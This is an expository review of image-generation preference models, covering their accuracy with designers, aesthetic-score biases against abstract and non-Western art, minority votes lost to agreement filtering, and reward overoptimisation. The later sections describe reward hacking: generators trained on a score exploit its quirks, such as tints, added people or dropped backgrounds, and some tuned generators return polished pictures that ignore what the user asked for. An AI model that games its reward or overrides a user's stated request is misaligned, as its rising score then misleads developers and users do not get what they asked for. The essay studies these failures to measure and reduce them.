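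The two studies also measure success differently, and an average error can't be converted into a correlation without knowing how much a person's ratings vary. If someone's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, guessing their mean every time would miss by about 0.64 points on average. An average error of 0.55 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.5, or about 0.7 if the standard deviation were 1.0. Abe and colleagues prefer the average error because a rank correlation ignores how far off each prediction is. But they don't compare their system with always guessing each person's mean rating, so it is hard to tell how much the system learned about which photographs each person liked.

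Bethi and colleagues also blame noise in individual ratings, which they infer from the low correlations rather than from repeated ratings. But a low correlation could equally occur because the network's features miss what a consistent rater responds to.

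## Judges, styles and periods missing from the data

A preference model can predict the choices of the people who supplied its training data and still fail with other judges, other styles or people in a later period. High accuracy on its own test set doesn't rule this out, because developers usually draw the test pairs from the same people and the same kinds of picture as the training pairs.

### Designers judging posters

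In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional graphic designers to compare posters, flyers, logos and similar work by four recent image generators. Two panels of five designers judged nine criteria between them, such as colour harmony, typography and whether the layout matched the brief, with 80 briefs for each criterion. For every brief, each designer on the panel compared all six pairs of the four designs. The researchers then checked how often a preference model picked the design that most of the panel preferred.

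HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, picked it in 54.3% of pairs, PickScore in 52.2% and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor in 49.9%. Guessing would give 50%. On their own test sets, HPSv2 had reached 83.3% and PickScore 70.5%.

The designers didn't agree much with one another either. Zhu and colleagues report an average rank correlation of about 0.15 between two members of a panel, so two designers preferred the same design in about 58% of pairs. Agreement was highest (61%) on whether the requested text appeared correctly and lowest (55%) on colour harmony. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs. They split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%.

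These splits also show how well a model could be expected to do. The researchers put a single designer's accuracy at 74.1%, but they count her own vote as part of the majority she has to match. A fairer test compares her with the other four. In a four-to-one split, four of the five designers match the rest of the panel. In a three-to-two split, each of the three on the winning side faces a tie among the others, which can count as half right, and the two on the losing side are wrong. A designer's average accuracy is then

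0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60.

HPSv2.1 is about 6 points worse than a fellow designer. A small network trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1%, about as good as another designer, but it was the best of several versions compared on the same pairs.

The gap could come from the judges or the material. Nobody showed the same posters to people who aren't designers, so the study can't separate the two. The four generators also came out between December 2025 and February 2026, well after the developers of PickScore and HPSv2 collected their votes. Training on the wrong people's votes can't be the whole explanation, because six general vision-language models did no better (50.9% to 53.9%). Their answers often depended on which picture came first, and the researchers counted those answers as half right.

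Results for single criteria are more informative than the averages. The LAION predictor, which isn't given the brief, agreed with the designers on 56.4% of pairs when they judged mood, but on only 41.1% when they judged whether the words on a poster were correct. For text, then, the designers more often preferred the picture with the lower aesthetic score.

### Who trained the LAION predictor

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed the making of the LAION predictor from its code, its datasets, a blog post and an unlisted video. Christoph Schuhmann trained it on three collections:

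- AVA, with about 255,500 photographs. Members of an English-language photography contest site rated them between 2002 and 2012, giving each about 210 ratings.
- About 146,000 generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings.
- About 26,700 images, collected to help the model judge pictures containing text, which 18 volunteers rated.

Most images in the second and third collections have only one rating, so each of those scores fully reflects one person's private taste and noise. Schuhmann chose the model's design partly by looking at its results, and said he weighted the collections according to his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues conclude that he built the predictor to suit his own taste, but contest voters rated about 60% of the training images, so the result is more a mixture of their taste and his.

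Merging the collections also combined ratings that answered different questions. The AI enthusiasts rated how good an image was, whereas contest voters rated how good a photograph was for a set theme. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings, so a model that learns from the ratings without the themes may learn that frightening pictures are bad.

The researchers used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, a threshold that developers often use for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 55 of which were by Hokusai or Hiroshige. None came from the Islamic or Egyptian departments, or from the department of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania.

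Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", a preference for white, Western taste. But the museum's departments also hold different kinds of work, and the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects. The median score was 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, at 4.29. The museum scores are therefore weak evidence of a bias against non-Western art as such, though a developer who used this threshold would exclude nearly all of that art.

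The evidence of a bias between styles is much stronger, because the researchers also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western painting. Median scores were about 5.9 for portraits, landscapes and city views, and 4.94 for abstract paintings. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. Filtering a training set at 4.5 would keep most of the abstract paintings, while filtering it at 6.5 would remove them all.

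Taylor and colleagues suggest describing the predictor as a measure of photorealism, but Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score (5.89) than Realist ones (5.87). Ma and colleagues found that the predictor was strongly biased towards oil paintings, and trained a replacement on 20,000 images before selecting photographs for HPSv3's dataset. A preference for recognisable scenes in a traditional style would fit both findings better than a preference for photorealism.

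The bias may extend to people. Among the 1.2 billion images scored 4.5 or more, those whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Of the roughly 625,000 images that reached 6.5, 15,706 had captions mentioning women and 102 had captions containing "gay" or "gays". However, captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows. More than half of the selected images came from 25 websites, many of them used by independent artists and photographers, who may caption images differently from an online shop.

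### When the prompt asks for an unattractive picture

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues tested whether preference models give a higher score to the picture that matches the prompt when the prompt asks for something most people dislike. They used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to rewrite 300 ordinary captions, adding features such as blur, clashing colour, poor lighting or negative emotion. Ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. The researchers then gave the preference models pairs of these pictures with the rewritten caption and checked which picture scored higher.

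They also ran a narrower test on emotion. They generated pictures of happy people and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to keep everything else the same. Given a prompt describing the negative emotion, a scoring model was right if it scored the edited picture higher than the original.

| Scoring model | Trained on preferences? | Chose the better match for the rewritten prompt | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
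|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2 (version 2.1 for the rewritten prompts) | Yes | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

BLIP and CLIP learned only to match pictures with text, so their results show that the prompts weren't too hard to follow. HPSv3 did worse than guessing because it usually gave the higher score to the picture that ignored the request. But PickScore, which was also trained on preferences, scored 85.1%, so such training doesn't always have this effect.

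Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and chose which picture was the better match. Its agreement with human ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5-Chat, used as a second check, agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85.3% of pairs. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little, but errors in Qwen3-VL's choices can't explain HPSv3's result. Even if 15% of the choices were wrong and every error had counted against HPSv3, correcting the errors would raise its accuracy only to about 53%.

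Removing tied pairs is a bigger problem for interpreting the high scores. Judging by the paper's other accuracy statistics, the right answer in at least about 90% of the remaining pairs was the picture made from the rewritten prompt. A program that always chose the less attractive picture would therefore have scored very well without using the prompts at all. A high score doesn't prove that a model took the request into account, though the test is still good evidence that HPSv3 favors polish over matching the request.

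BLIP didn't supply the answers in either test, so its results in the table aren't circular. The researchers used it for measurement elsewhere, including to check whether generated faces showed the emotion in the prompt. BLIP misclassified 21% of the fearful pictures, so its results for fear are less trustworthy than those for anger or sadness.

### Generators and real paintings

The same study compared generators with versions that developers had trained towards higher preference scores. One of these, DanceFlux, failed to follow about 64% of the rewritten prompts, meaning that its picture for the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture for the original caption did. Its faces had an average BLIP score of 0.61 on prompts for happiness and 0.27 on prompts for anger, while those from the original FLUX.1-dev scored about 0.50 on both.

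The evidence from other generators is less consistent. Playground v2.5, a heavily tuned relative of Stable Diffusion XL, also followed the rewritten prompts significantly less often than the generator it was compared with. For a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore, the difference was not significant (p = 0.57), although its pictures still scored as more polished on HPSv3. Flux Krea, tuned to its development team's taste, followed the prompts better than the other Flux generators, perhaps because its developers started from a less processed model. Google's Nano Banana did well on both ordinary requests and requests for unattractive pictures, so a generator can be good at both.

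In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression*, a poster on the same research, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) also compare pictures that DanceFlux and Flux Krea made from prompts about political subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. According to the poster, DanceFlux turned the criticism into something polished while Flux Krea kept it, and HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs.

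Real paintings also get low scores. *Position* reports an average HPSv3 score of 5.86 for about 10,000 paintings. In Ma and colleagues' published ranking, nine of the eleven generators averaged higher, all except Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and, according to the poster, Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73. The comparison with the generators is loose, because their pictures came from one set of prompts and the paintings had captions written by a vision-language model. These captions matched the paintings very well when measured with BLIP, so poor captions probably don't explain the low scores.

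HPSv3 predicts which picture its annotators would choose, so a low score for *The Scream* may be a correct prediction. Nobody asked the annotators, but they might well have preferred a glossy generated landscape to a Munch. If so, the model is accurate about its annotators, and the mistake is to use its score as a measure of art. Hume would have considered a century of admiration for Munch better evidence than a choice an annotator made in a few seconds.

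### A default that pleases most people

A developer could reply that someone who types "a harbour at dusk" probably wants an attractive harbour, and that a default which pleases most users is sensible. Blur and bad lighting are also usually faults. *Position* accepts that a system may favour common taste by default, but argues that it should give way when a user explicitly asks for something else. It says that only one feature in the test, lack of clarity, might count as a technical flaw, and that photographers use even that deliberately. It also argues that developers shouldn't sacrifice minorities to please the majority, and don't need to, since systems such as Nano Banana can serve both.

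The reply is sound for prompts that leave the style open, but the study tested prompts that specified a style. If someone asks for an angry face and the generator returns a cheerful one, it has failed at the task, even if most people prefer cheerful faces.

Guo and colleagues say that such systems also change their users, an effect they call *reversed alignment*. They describe two loops. In the private one, a user asks for decay or grief, keeps getting glossy pictures, and gradually comes to see them as good output. In the public one, polished pictures fill people's feeds, viewers come to see them as normal, and viewers' votes train the next model. CVI Lab's *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that steers its output away from the user's stated goal and back towards the developer's norm.

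The experiments support the narrower claim for some generators. They didn't follow any users over time, so they give no direct evidence that people's tastes change. Cutting's exposure experiment makes the public loop plausible, because students' preferences shifted after a few brief showings. But repeated exposure made people like Kinkade's paintings less, so seeing many glossy pictures could also make people tire of them.

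### How filtering for agreement removes a minority

HPSv3's low scores for unconventional pictures may partly come from how its developers chose the training pairs. They screened annotators with the entry test described earlier, then discarded annotated pairs below a 95% confidence threshold. This filtering can nearly erase a minority taste from the data, even if the minority is large and its members passed the test.

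Suppose 30% of people prefer a grainy photograph to a clean version of it. Nine annotators vote on such a pair, and the developer keeps it only if at least eight of them agree. (Ma and colleagues give an example of a pair with eight of nine votes on one side and a confidence score of 0.98, which would pass their threshold.) The chance that at least eight choose the clean version is

0.7⁹ + 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸ = 0.196,

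and the chance that at least eight choose the grainy one is

0.3⁹ + 9 × 0.7 × 0.3⁸ = 0.0004.

The filter removes about 80% of such pairs. In the rest, the clean version wins more than 99.7% of the time, so a preference held by 30% of people appears in about one label in 450. A Bradley-Terry model would score the two versions 0.85 points apart if fitted to individual votes, but about 6.1 points apart if fitted to the filtered labels, and would then predict that almost nobody prefers grain.

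Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but without repeated judgements a developer can't tell careless votes from stable, opposite tastes. Evidence from AVA suggests that the photographs that divide voters are often the interesting ones. According to Taylor and colleagues, AVA's creators found that the photographs voters disagreed on most tended to be unconventional, for example because they used photographic techniques in new ways. AVA keeps the full spread of votes for each photograph, but the LAION predictor learned only from the averages.

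*Position* overstates the filtering of HPSv3's training data when it says the developers used only high-agreement pairs. Of about 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 passed the confidence threshold, and a filtering model selected another 250,000 from the older HPSv2 dataset. The remaining 620,000 or so came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney, so the training data included some minority choices.

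The annotators' instructions may matter as much as the filter. Ma and colleagues told them to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, not just how well the picture matched the text. Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures for prompts they had written themselves. This could help explain why PickScore followed the unattractive prompts so much better than HPSv3 did. The two models also use different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without the divided pairs and compare the results on unconventional pictures.

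Nearly 89% of the annotators for HPSv3's dataset were between 18 and 40, so the dataset probably captured little of older people's taste, even before filtering. Ma and colleagues count the annotators' familiarity with current fashion as an advantage, which it is for a developer who wants to predict what young adults like now.

Data from small expert panels can also fail to represent a minority's taste. In each of the TASTE panels, Zhu and colleagues found one designer who consistently agreed least with the others, and they suggest weighting the training data by agreement or collecting a second round of judgements. They also conclude that the panels contained no rival camps, because majority votes rarely formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but rival camps can exist without producing a cycle. If three designers rank four posters in one order and two rank them in exactly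 the reverse order, the majority vote always matches the three and forms no cycle, so this test would miss the other two, however consistent their taste.

### What Paris would have chosen in 1865

Even a model trained on everybody alive would leave out the judgement of later generations. In *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, Li (2026) compares preference-tuned generators to the Paris Salon, the official exhibition that dominated French art in the nineteenth century. Li argues that a model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting, and that this score would have been correct about Parisians but "wrong about history".

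*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a generator trained to please people now will avoid whatever they would reject, and calls this the Salon Effect. Impressionism, Cubism and the Bauhaus were all rejected before they succeeded. Li allows one exception, the Renaissance, which patrons of the time largely welcomed, and so limits the claim to movements that overturned an entrenched taste. The narrower claim is safer but less informative, because a movement that overturns a taste most people hold will almost inevitably meet resistance at first.

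The Salon's jury accepted *Olympia* in 1865, but visitors and critics mocked it. A model trained on the jury's decisions could have rated the painting higher than one trained on visitors' reactions from the same year.

The main objection to Li's argument is that most rejected work stayed rejected. If contemporaries reject 600 of 1,000 paintings, including all ten that later generations will admire, a rejected painting still has only a 1 in 60 chance of being one of the ten. A developer who rewarded unpopularity would mostly get bad pictures. People also remember the rejected painters who later became famous and forget the rest, which makes rejection look like a better sign of quality than it is.

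Li argues that styles develop as answers to particular materials, technologies and beliefs, and that a model trained on finished works copies their surface without the problem they were answering. Li therefore recommends "constraint injection", in which the person using a generator supplies a constraint for the work to answer, rather than a reward for unpopularity. This might produce more original work, but someone would still have to decide which results were good, with only current taste to judge by.

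The test results described earlier provide little evidence about changes in taste over shorter periods. PickScore did much worse on HPSv3's test set than on the older HPSv2 one, but the newer set used different annotators and newer image generators, so the drop doesn't show that taste changed.

Keeping minority votes would preserve some evidence that a later public could use. Émile Zola called *Olympia* a masterpiece in 1867, when most critics still disliked it. In a dataset collected that year, a filter for 95% agreement would have deleted his vote. But even if the vote had been kept, it would have looked the same as votes for paintings that have since been forgotten.

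## What happens when a generator is trained on the score

A score that is often wrong about single pictures can still rank generators well, because its errors cancel out over thousands of pictures. When a developer optimises for the score, the errors accumulate instead, because searching for the highest-scoring pictures also selects the ones whose scores are most inflated.

### Picking the best of many

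The simplest way to optimise a score leaves the generator unchanged. In best-of-*n* selection, a developer makes *n* pictures from one prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. Suppose that the proxy (the score) and the target (the value people find in a picture) follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The highest of 100 random scores is about 2.5 on average. The expected target value is 0.7 times the score, so the chosen picture is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. Under these assumptions, selecting from more pictures widens the gap between the score and the target, but the expected target value keeps rising.

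The assumption about errors matters most. Suppose instead that one picture in 1,000 has a quirk, such as a purple sheen, that adds 10 standard deviations to its score regardless of its quality. The table gives the average score and target value of the chosen picture in each case.

| Pictures to choose from | Score, normal errors | Target, normal errors | Score, with the quirk | Target, with the quirk |
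|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 1.1 |

With the quirk, choosing from 1,000 pictures gives a worse result than choosing from 100, even though the score more than doubles. A developer who tested the model on random pairs would almost certainly miss the quirk, because it affects only about one pair in 500 and lowers an accuracy of about 75% by roughly 0.05 percentage points.

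The target recovers slightly at 10,000 because there are then several quirky pictures with the same bonus, and the better ones win. If errors have no upper limit, this recovery disappears because the winner is the picture with the largest error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when a proxy's errors are independent of the target and have heavy tails (extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution), strong selection can leave the target no better than before selection. If the tails are light instead, the target keeps improving.

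They also show why a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original version, using the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes its own outputs than the original did. Suppose one output in a million has an error so large that its score is 1,000 standard deviations above average. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 standard deviations, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100 selection. The penalty therefore hardly discourages the change, even though it doesn't improve the target.

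Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in existing reward models for language and found results consistent with light ones. Their theorem therefore shows what a score's errors could do, but there is no direct evidence that image scores behave this way. Training still carries a risk that best-of-*n* avoids by choosing only among pictures the generator already makes. Training can produce pictures that the original generator would almost never have made and that no rater has judged, so a correlation of 0.7 on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of the score's accuracy on them.

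### Three ways to train on a score

Generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. A preference model normally scores the finished picture, so a training method has to use that score to adjust the steps that produced the picture.

DDPO, the method introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treats each step as a decision. It generates a batch of pictures and makes the steps behind the above-average ones more probable. In its basic form, it changes the generator's weights in the direction

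average of [*A* × Σ ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *c*)],

where *c* is the prompt, *x*ₜ is the picture with *t* steps of noise left, and *A* is the picture's score minus the average, divided by the spread of scores. This needs only the score itself, so it also works with a program that counts wolves. But every step receives the same *A*, whether or not it helped.

A neural network that scores pictures can also be used to calculate how each small change to a picture would alter its score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called DRaFT that uses this. DRaFT traces the effect of the generator's weights through the denoising steps to the score, then adjusts the weights to raise the score. On the LAION aesthetic score, it was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Tracing the effect through only the last step worked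 better than tracing it through all 50, where the calculated changes became unstably large.

That shortcut may make overoptimisation worse. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one generator on the early, noisiest quarter of the process, one on the late, cleanest quarter and one on the whole of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three pictures and marked the worst for faults such as excessive smoothness or saturation. They marked pictures from the generator trained only on the late quarter substantially more often. The early steps settle the layout, while the late ones refine texture and colour, where a score's simple biases are easy to exploit.

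Group-based methods, such as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, are reinforcement learning with a different baseline. They make several pictures from the same prompt and compare each picture's score with the group's average. If four pictures of a harbour score 5, 6, 6 and 7, training makes the one that scored 7 more probable and the one that scored 5 less probable. The usual formula also divides by the group's spread, so scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.01 and 6.02 give exactly the same training signal. The generator learns from these differences even though they may be far smaller than the score's error.

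Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace the group with a second network that predicts the final score from a half-finished picture, which lets them judge individual steps. Their method scored higher than both DDPO and a group-based method on all five rewards tested. They point out that a stronger optimiser also exposes a score's faults more clearly.

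### The curve for language models and its missing counterpart

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones and followed the large model's score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the large model's score changed by approximately

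*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* selection, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it fades, and both depend on the size of the smaller reward model. In both cases the large model's score rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-*n*, it peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Using the large model made it affordable to collect enough labels to fit these curves, but its scores, like the smaller model's, are not human judgements.

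Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to this design for images in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on one learned score and tracked PickScore, which they kept out of training. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. PickScore is also a learned score, though, and may share errors with the one they optimised. Shen and colleagues asked people, but only about finished generators. Fitting Gao's curve to human judgements would require new votes at many stages of the same training run. Neither team collected these, so we can't tell from either study when people's approval peaked.

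### What overoptimised pictures look like

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION score with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator collapsed into making very similar high-scoring images. In a related experiment with HPSv2, a style learned from the same 45 animal prompts carried over to other subjects.

Different scores push generators towards different faults. Shen and colleagues describe a bias towards reddish tones in HPSv2, purple images in PickScore and overexposure in ImageReward. Liu and colleagues found that late in training, in examples shown after 780 steps, their generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned. It also drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. Their reward model gave higher scores to pictures containing people, which explains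 the added people. It also tended to score an attractive picture with small mismatches above a plainer one that followed the prompt exactly.

Training on scores that don't measure taste can cause similar failures. Liang and colleagues also trained on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The generator drew the objects but left out much of the background. The researchers consider this worse than the effect of preference scores, which lead generators to fall back on a few favoured styles and colours. Preference scores cover the whole picture, though crudely.

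### Whether people see an improvement

The clearest evidence that a rising score can mislead comes from human ratings. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the score. Trained annotators, five for each prompt, then rated the pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The table gives the share of "excellent" ratings. ReFL is a method related to DRaFT, and DRaFT-LV is a more efficient version of DRaFT. SRPO is the method Shen and colleagues propose.

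| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

The three established methods all raised the score, but none increased the share of pictures rated excellent overall. The drop for DRaFT-LV is small enough that it could be chance. The table counts only the top rating, so it doesn't show whether a method turned some poor pictures into decent ones. SRPO had by far the best human ratings but no gain in HPSv2.1, so a developer who relied on that score would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing.

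In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch with ImageReward. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts with five methods and had five raters compare each pair of pictures for 400 prompts. On prompts like those used in training, ReFL had the highest average ImageReward score, 1.29, but came fourth with the raters. Their own reinforcement learning method scored 0.85 and came first. The method that came second scored only 0.44. It trained on pictures from the original generator, giving more weight to those with high scores, so it could learn only from pictures like those the generator already made.

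These raters did prefer the winning method's pictures to the original generator's 80.3% of the time, so training on a learned score can produce a large improvement that people recognise. Stable Diffusion 2 was a weaker starting point than FLUX.1-dev and probably had more obvious faults to correct.

### Staying close and stopping early

The usual precaution is a KL penalty. Liang and colleagues found that it slowed the rise in the score but mostly delayed the faults rather than preventing them. Generators with similar scores made pictures with similar faults, whether or not they were trained with the penalty. They compared the pictures by eye and did not count the faults, but the result fits the theory, because a KL penalty limits how far a generator moves without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. Gao and colleagues had found much the same for text, and Liu and colleagues also report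 that such penalties delay overoptimisation.

Clark and colleagues tried a different way of keeping the generator close to the original. Their training leaves the original weights alone and learns a set of changes to add to them, so a developer can later multiply the changes by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the generator applies half of each change. They found that this reduced overfitting better than a KL penalty or early stopping did. It also lets someone compare pictures made at several strengths and choose one without retraining, but the result then depends partly on that person's judgment.

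Early stopping also requires another measure of quality, because the training score can't show when to stop. In practice, that measure is often another learned score. Methods stopped at the same training score can also differ in how much they worsen other measures. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until the average aesthetic score had risen from 5.5 to about 6.0, then compared the results on twelve other automatic measures. DDPO lowered the average scores on PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. It also lowered LPIPS, a measure of how much pictures differ from one another, from 0.646 to 0.601. Yan and colleagues' own method, which applies the preference score only in the middle steps, kept LPIPS at 0.653.

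TDPO, which was designed to prevent overoptimisation and estimates a separate reward for each denoising step, had one of the weakest results in that comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* and counted it as a success if training on one learned score also produced good results on others. In Yan and colleagues' test, it had the lowest ImageReward score of all seven methods (0.676, against 0.916 before training) and the lowest LPIPS (0.517). The comparison isn't quite fair, because TDPO had reached a slightly higher aesthetic score than the rest, and its developers recommend a fuller version that also resets parts of a network during training. Still, good results on a few learned scores evidently don't guarantee good results when somebody else runs the same kind of test. The aesthetic-score comparison involved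 no human judges. Yan and colleagues' user study, which favoured their method, covered generators trained on PickScore.

### Several scores at once

A quirk that raises one score may not raise another, so many developers train on a combination. When Liang and colleagues added HPSv2.1 to GenEval, the backgrounds returned and the scenes became richer. They report that combining scores made the faults milder and delayed them, but that shortcuts could still take over after enough training, so they recommend stopping early. Their generator also scored lower on each measure when trained on both, together with a third score for matching the prompt, than when trained on that measure alone. It reached 0.924 instead of 0.976 on GenEval, and 0.313 instead of 0.364 on HPSv2.1. These are all automatic measures, and the evidence that the faults became milder comes from inspecting pictures.

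Combining scores helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose four scores each correlate at 0.7 with the target. If their errors are unrelated, their average correlates at 0.89. If half of each score's error variance is common to all four, the average reaches only 0.78, and adding more such scores cannot raise it above 0.81. Image scores seem to share some errors. According to earlier work that Shen and colleagues cite, commonly used scores tend to favour smooth pictures with little detail. PickScore and HPSv3 also share some training data.

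Someone also has to decide how much each score counts. For their largest run, Clark and colleagues gave PickScore a weight of 10, HPSv2 a weight of 2 and the aesthetic score a weight of 0.05. The weights differ partly because the scores have different scales, and the team chose them after looking at samples. The resulting generator followed some prompts much better than the original did, but it sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple style. Shen and colleagues object that combining scores often just sets one bias against another, for example by using a score that favours dark pictures to offset one that favours saturated colour.

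### Relative rewards

Shen and colleagues try to subtract the bias instead. Their method, SRPO, scores each picture twice with the same preference model. The first time, the prompt begins with a description of what the developer wants, such as "realistic photo". The second time it begins with something the developer wants to avoid, such as "CG render". The reward is the difference:

reward = *r*(picture, wanted words + prompt) − *r*(picture, unwanted words + prompt).

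Suppose a reddish tint adds 0.03 to a picture's score regardless of the text. The tint adds the same amount to the reward and the penalty, so its effect cancels out and the generator gains nothing by turning pictures red. The full method also applies the reward and the penalty at different denoising steps and gives less weight to the late steps.

Human annotators rated 29.4% of the pictures excellent, the largest measured effect of any remedy described here. But they were rating realism and detail, and Shen and colleagues had trained the generator towards realism. A panel that cared more about imagination might have seen less improvement. The subtraction also removes only biases that are the same under both descriptions, so if the preference model associates realism with a particular kind of lighting, SRPO will reward that lighting.

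The method depends on qualities that a developer can name and the preference model recognises. It worked well for "painting", the most frequent such word in HPSv2's training data, but much less well for "cyberpunk", which is rare in that data and produced grid-like artefacts. People who are moved by a picture often can't say which words would have described it in advance.

### New human data

Unlike these methods, fresh votes give the preference model new information about its mistakes. If a generator has learned to exploit a purple sheen, a developer can have people vote on its pictures and then retrain the score on those votes. People who dislike the sheen will vote against it. In the worked example, the quirk would appear in about one of 1,000 randomly sampled pictures but in almost every picture from a generator that exploits it, so a few hundred votes might be enough to correct the score.

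Each correction to the score works only until training leads the generator to exploit another error, so developers need new votes after every round. Ban and colleagues graded their retrained generators with new Arena votes, but that result doesn't show how much repeated collection would add. An experiment could measure this by giving two teams the same generator and the same number of votes to collect. One team would collect all its votes before training, the other would collect them over several rounds, and new raters would compare the results.

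### Loss of variety

Even a score that measured average preference perfectly would reduce variety. The generator earns the most by always making the picture with the highest score, and a second, different picture earns nothing extra. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible generator produces each picture with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β).

Suppose the original generator makes muted and bright pictures of a harbour equally often, and 60% of people prefer the muted ones. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes scores the muted pictures 0.41 points higher. If β is 1, the trained generator makes muted pictures 60% of the time, matching the votes. If β is 0.1, it makes them 98% of the time. Only about one picture in 50 is then the bright kind that 40% of people prefer, even though the preference model is accurate.

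Language models show the same narrowing, and the raters may be part of the cause. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) presents evidence that people tend to prefer familiar, typical text even when two answers are equally good. If the score includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of a text's original probability, the formula above raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the original model picks one of two equally good opening lines 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and the more typical line appears 92% of the time. Cutting's experiments with Impressionist pictures suggest that votes on images could contain a similar bonus for the familiar.

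Models from different companies also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many language models open-ended requests and found strikingly similar answers, both within and between models. When asked for a metaphor about time, for instance, many compared it to a river. Similar training data could also explain this, so the finding doesn't show that preference training caused it. The study also found that reward models matched human ratings less well for answers on which raters disagreed, where there is the least basis for a single score.

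Developers can reward variety directly. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest scored whole batches of pictures by how evenly they represented different skin tones, and report that training the generator on this score made its output more diverse. This works for variation that someone has thought to measure, but a general reward for difference would also reward pictures that differ only by being bad.

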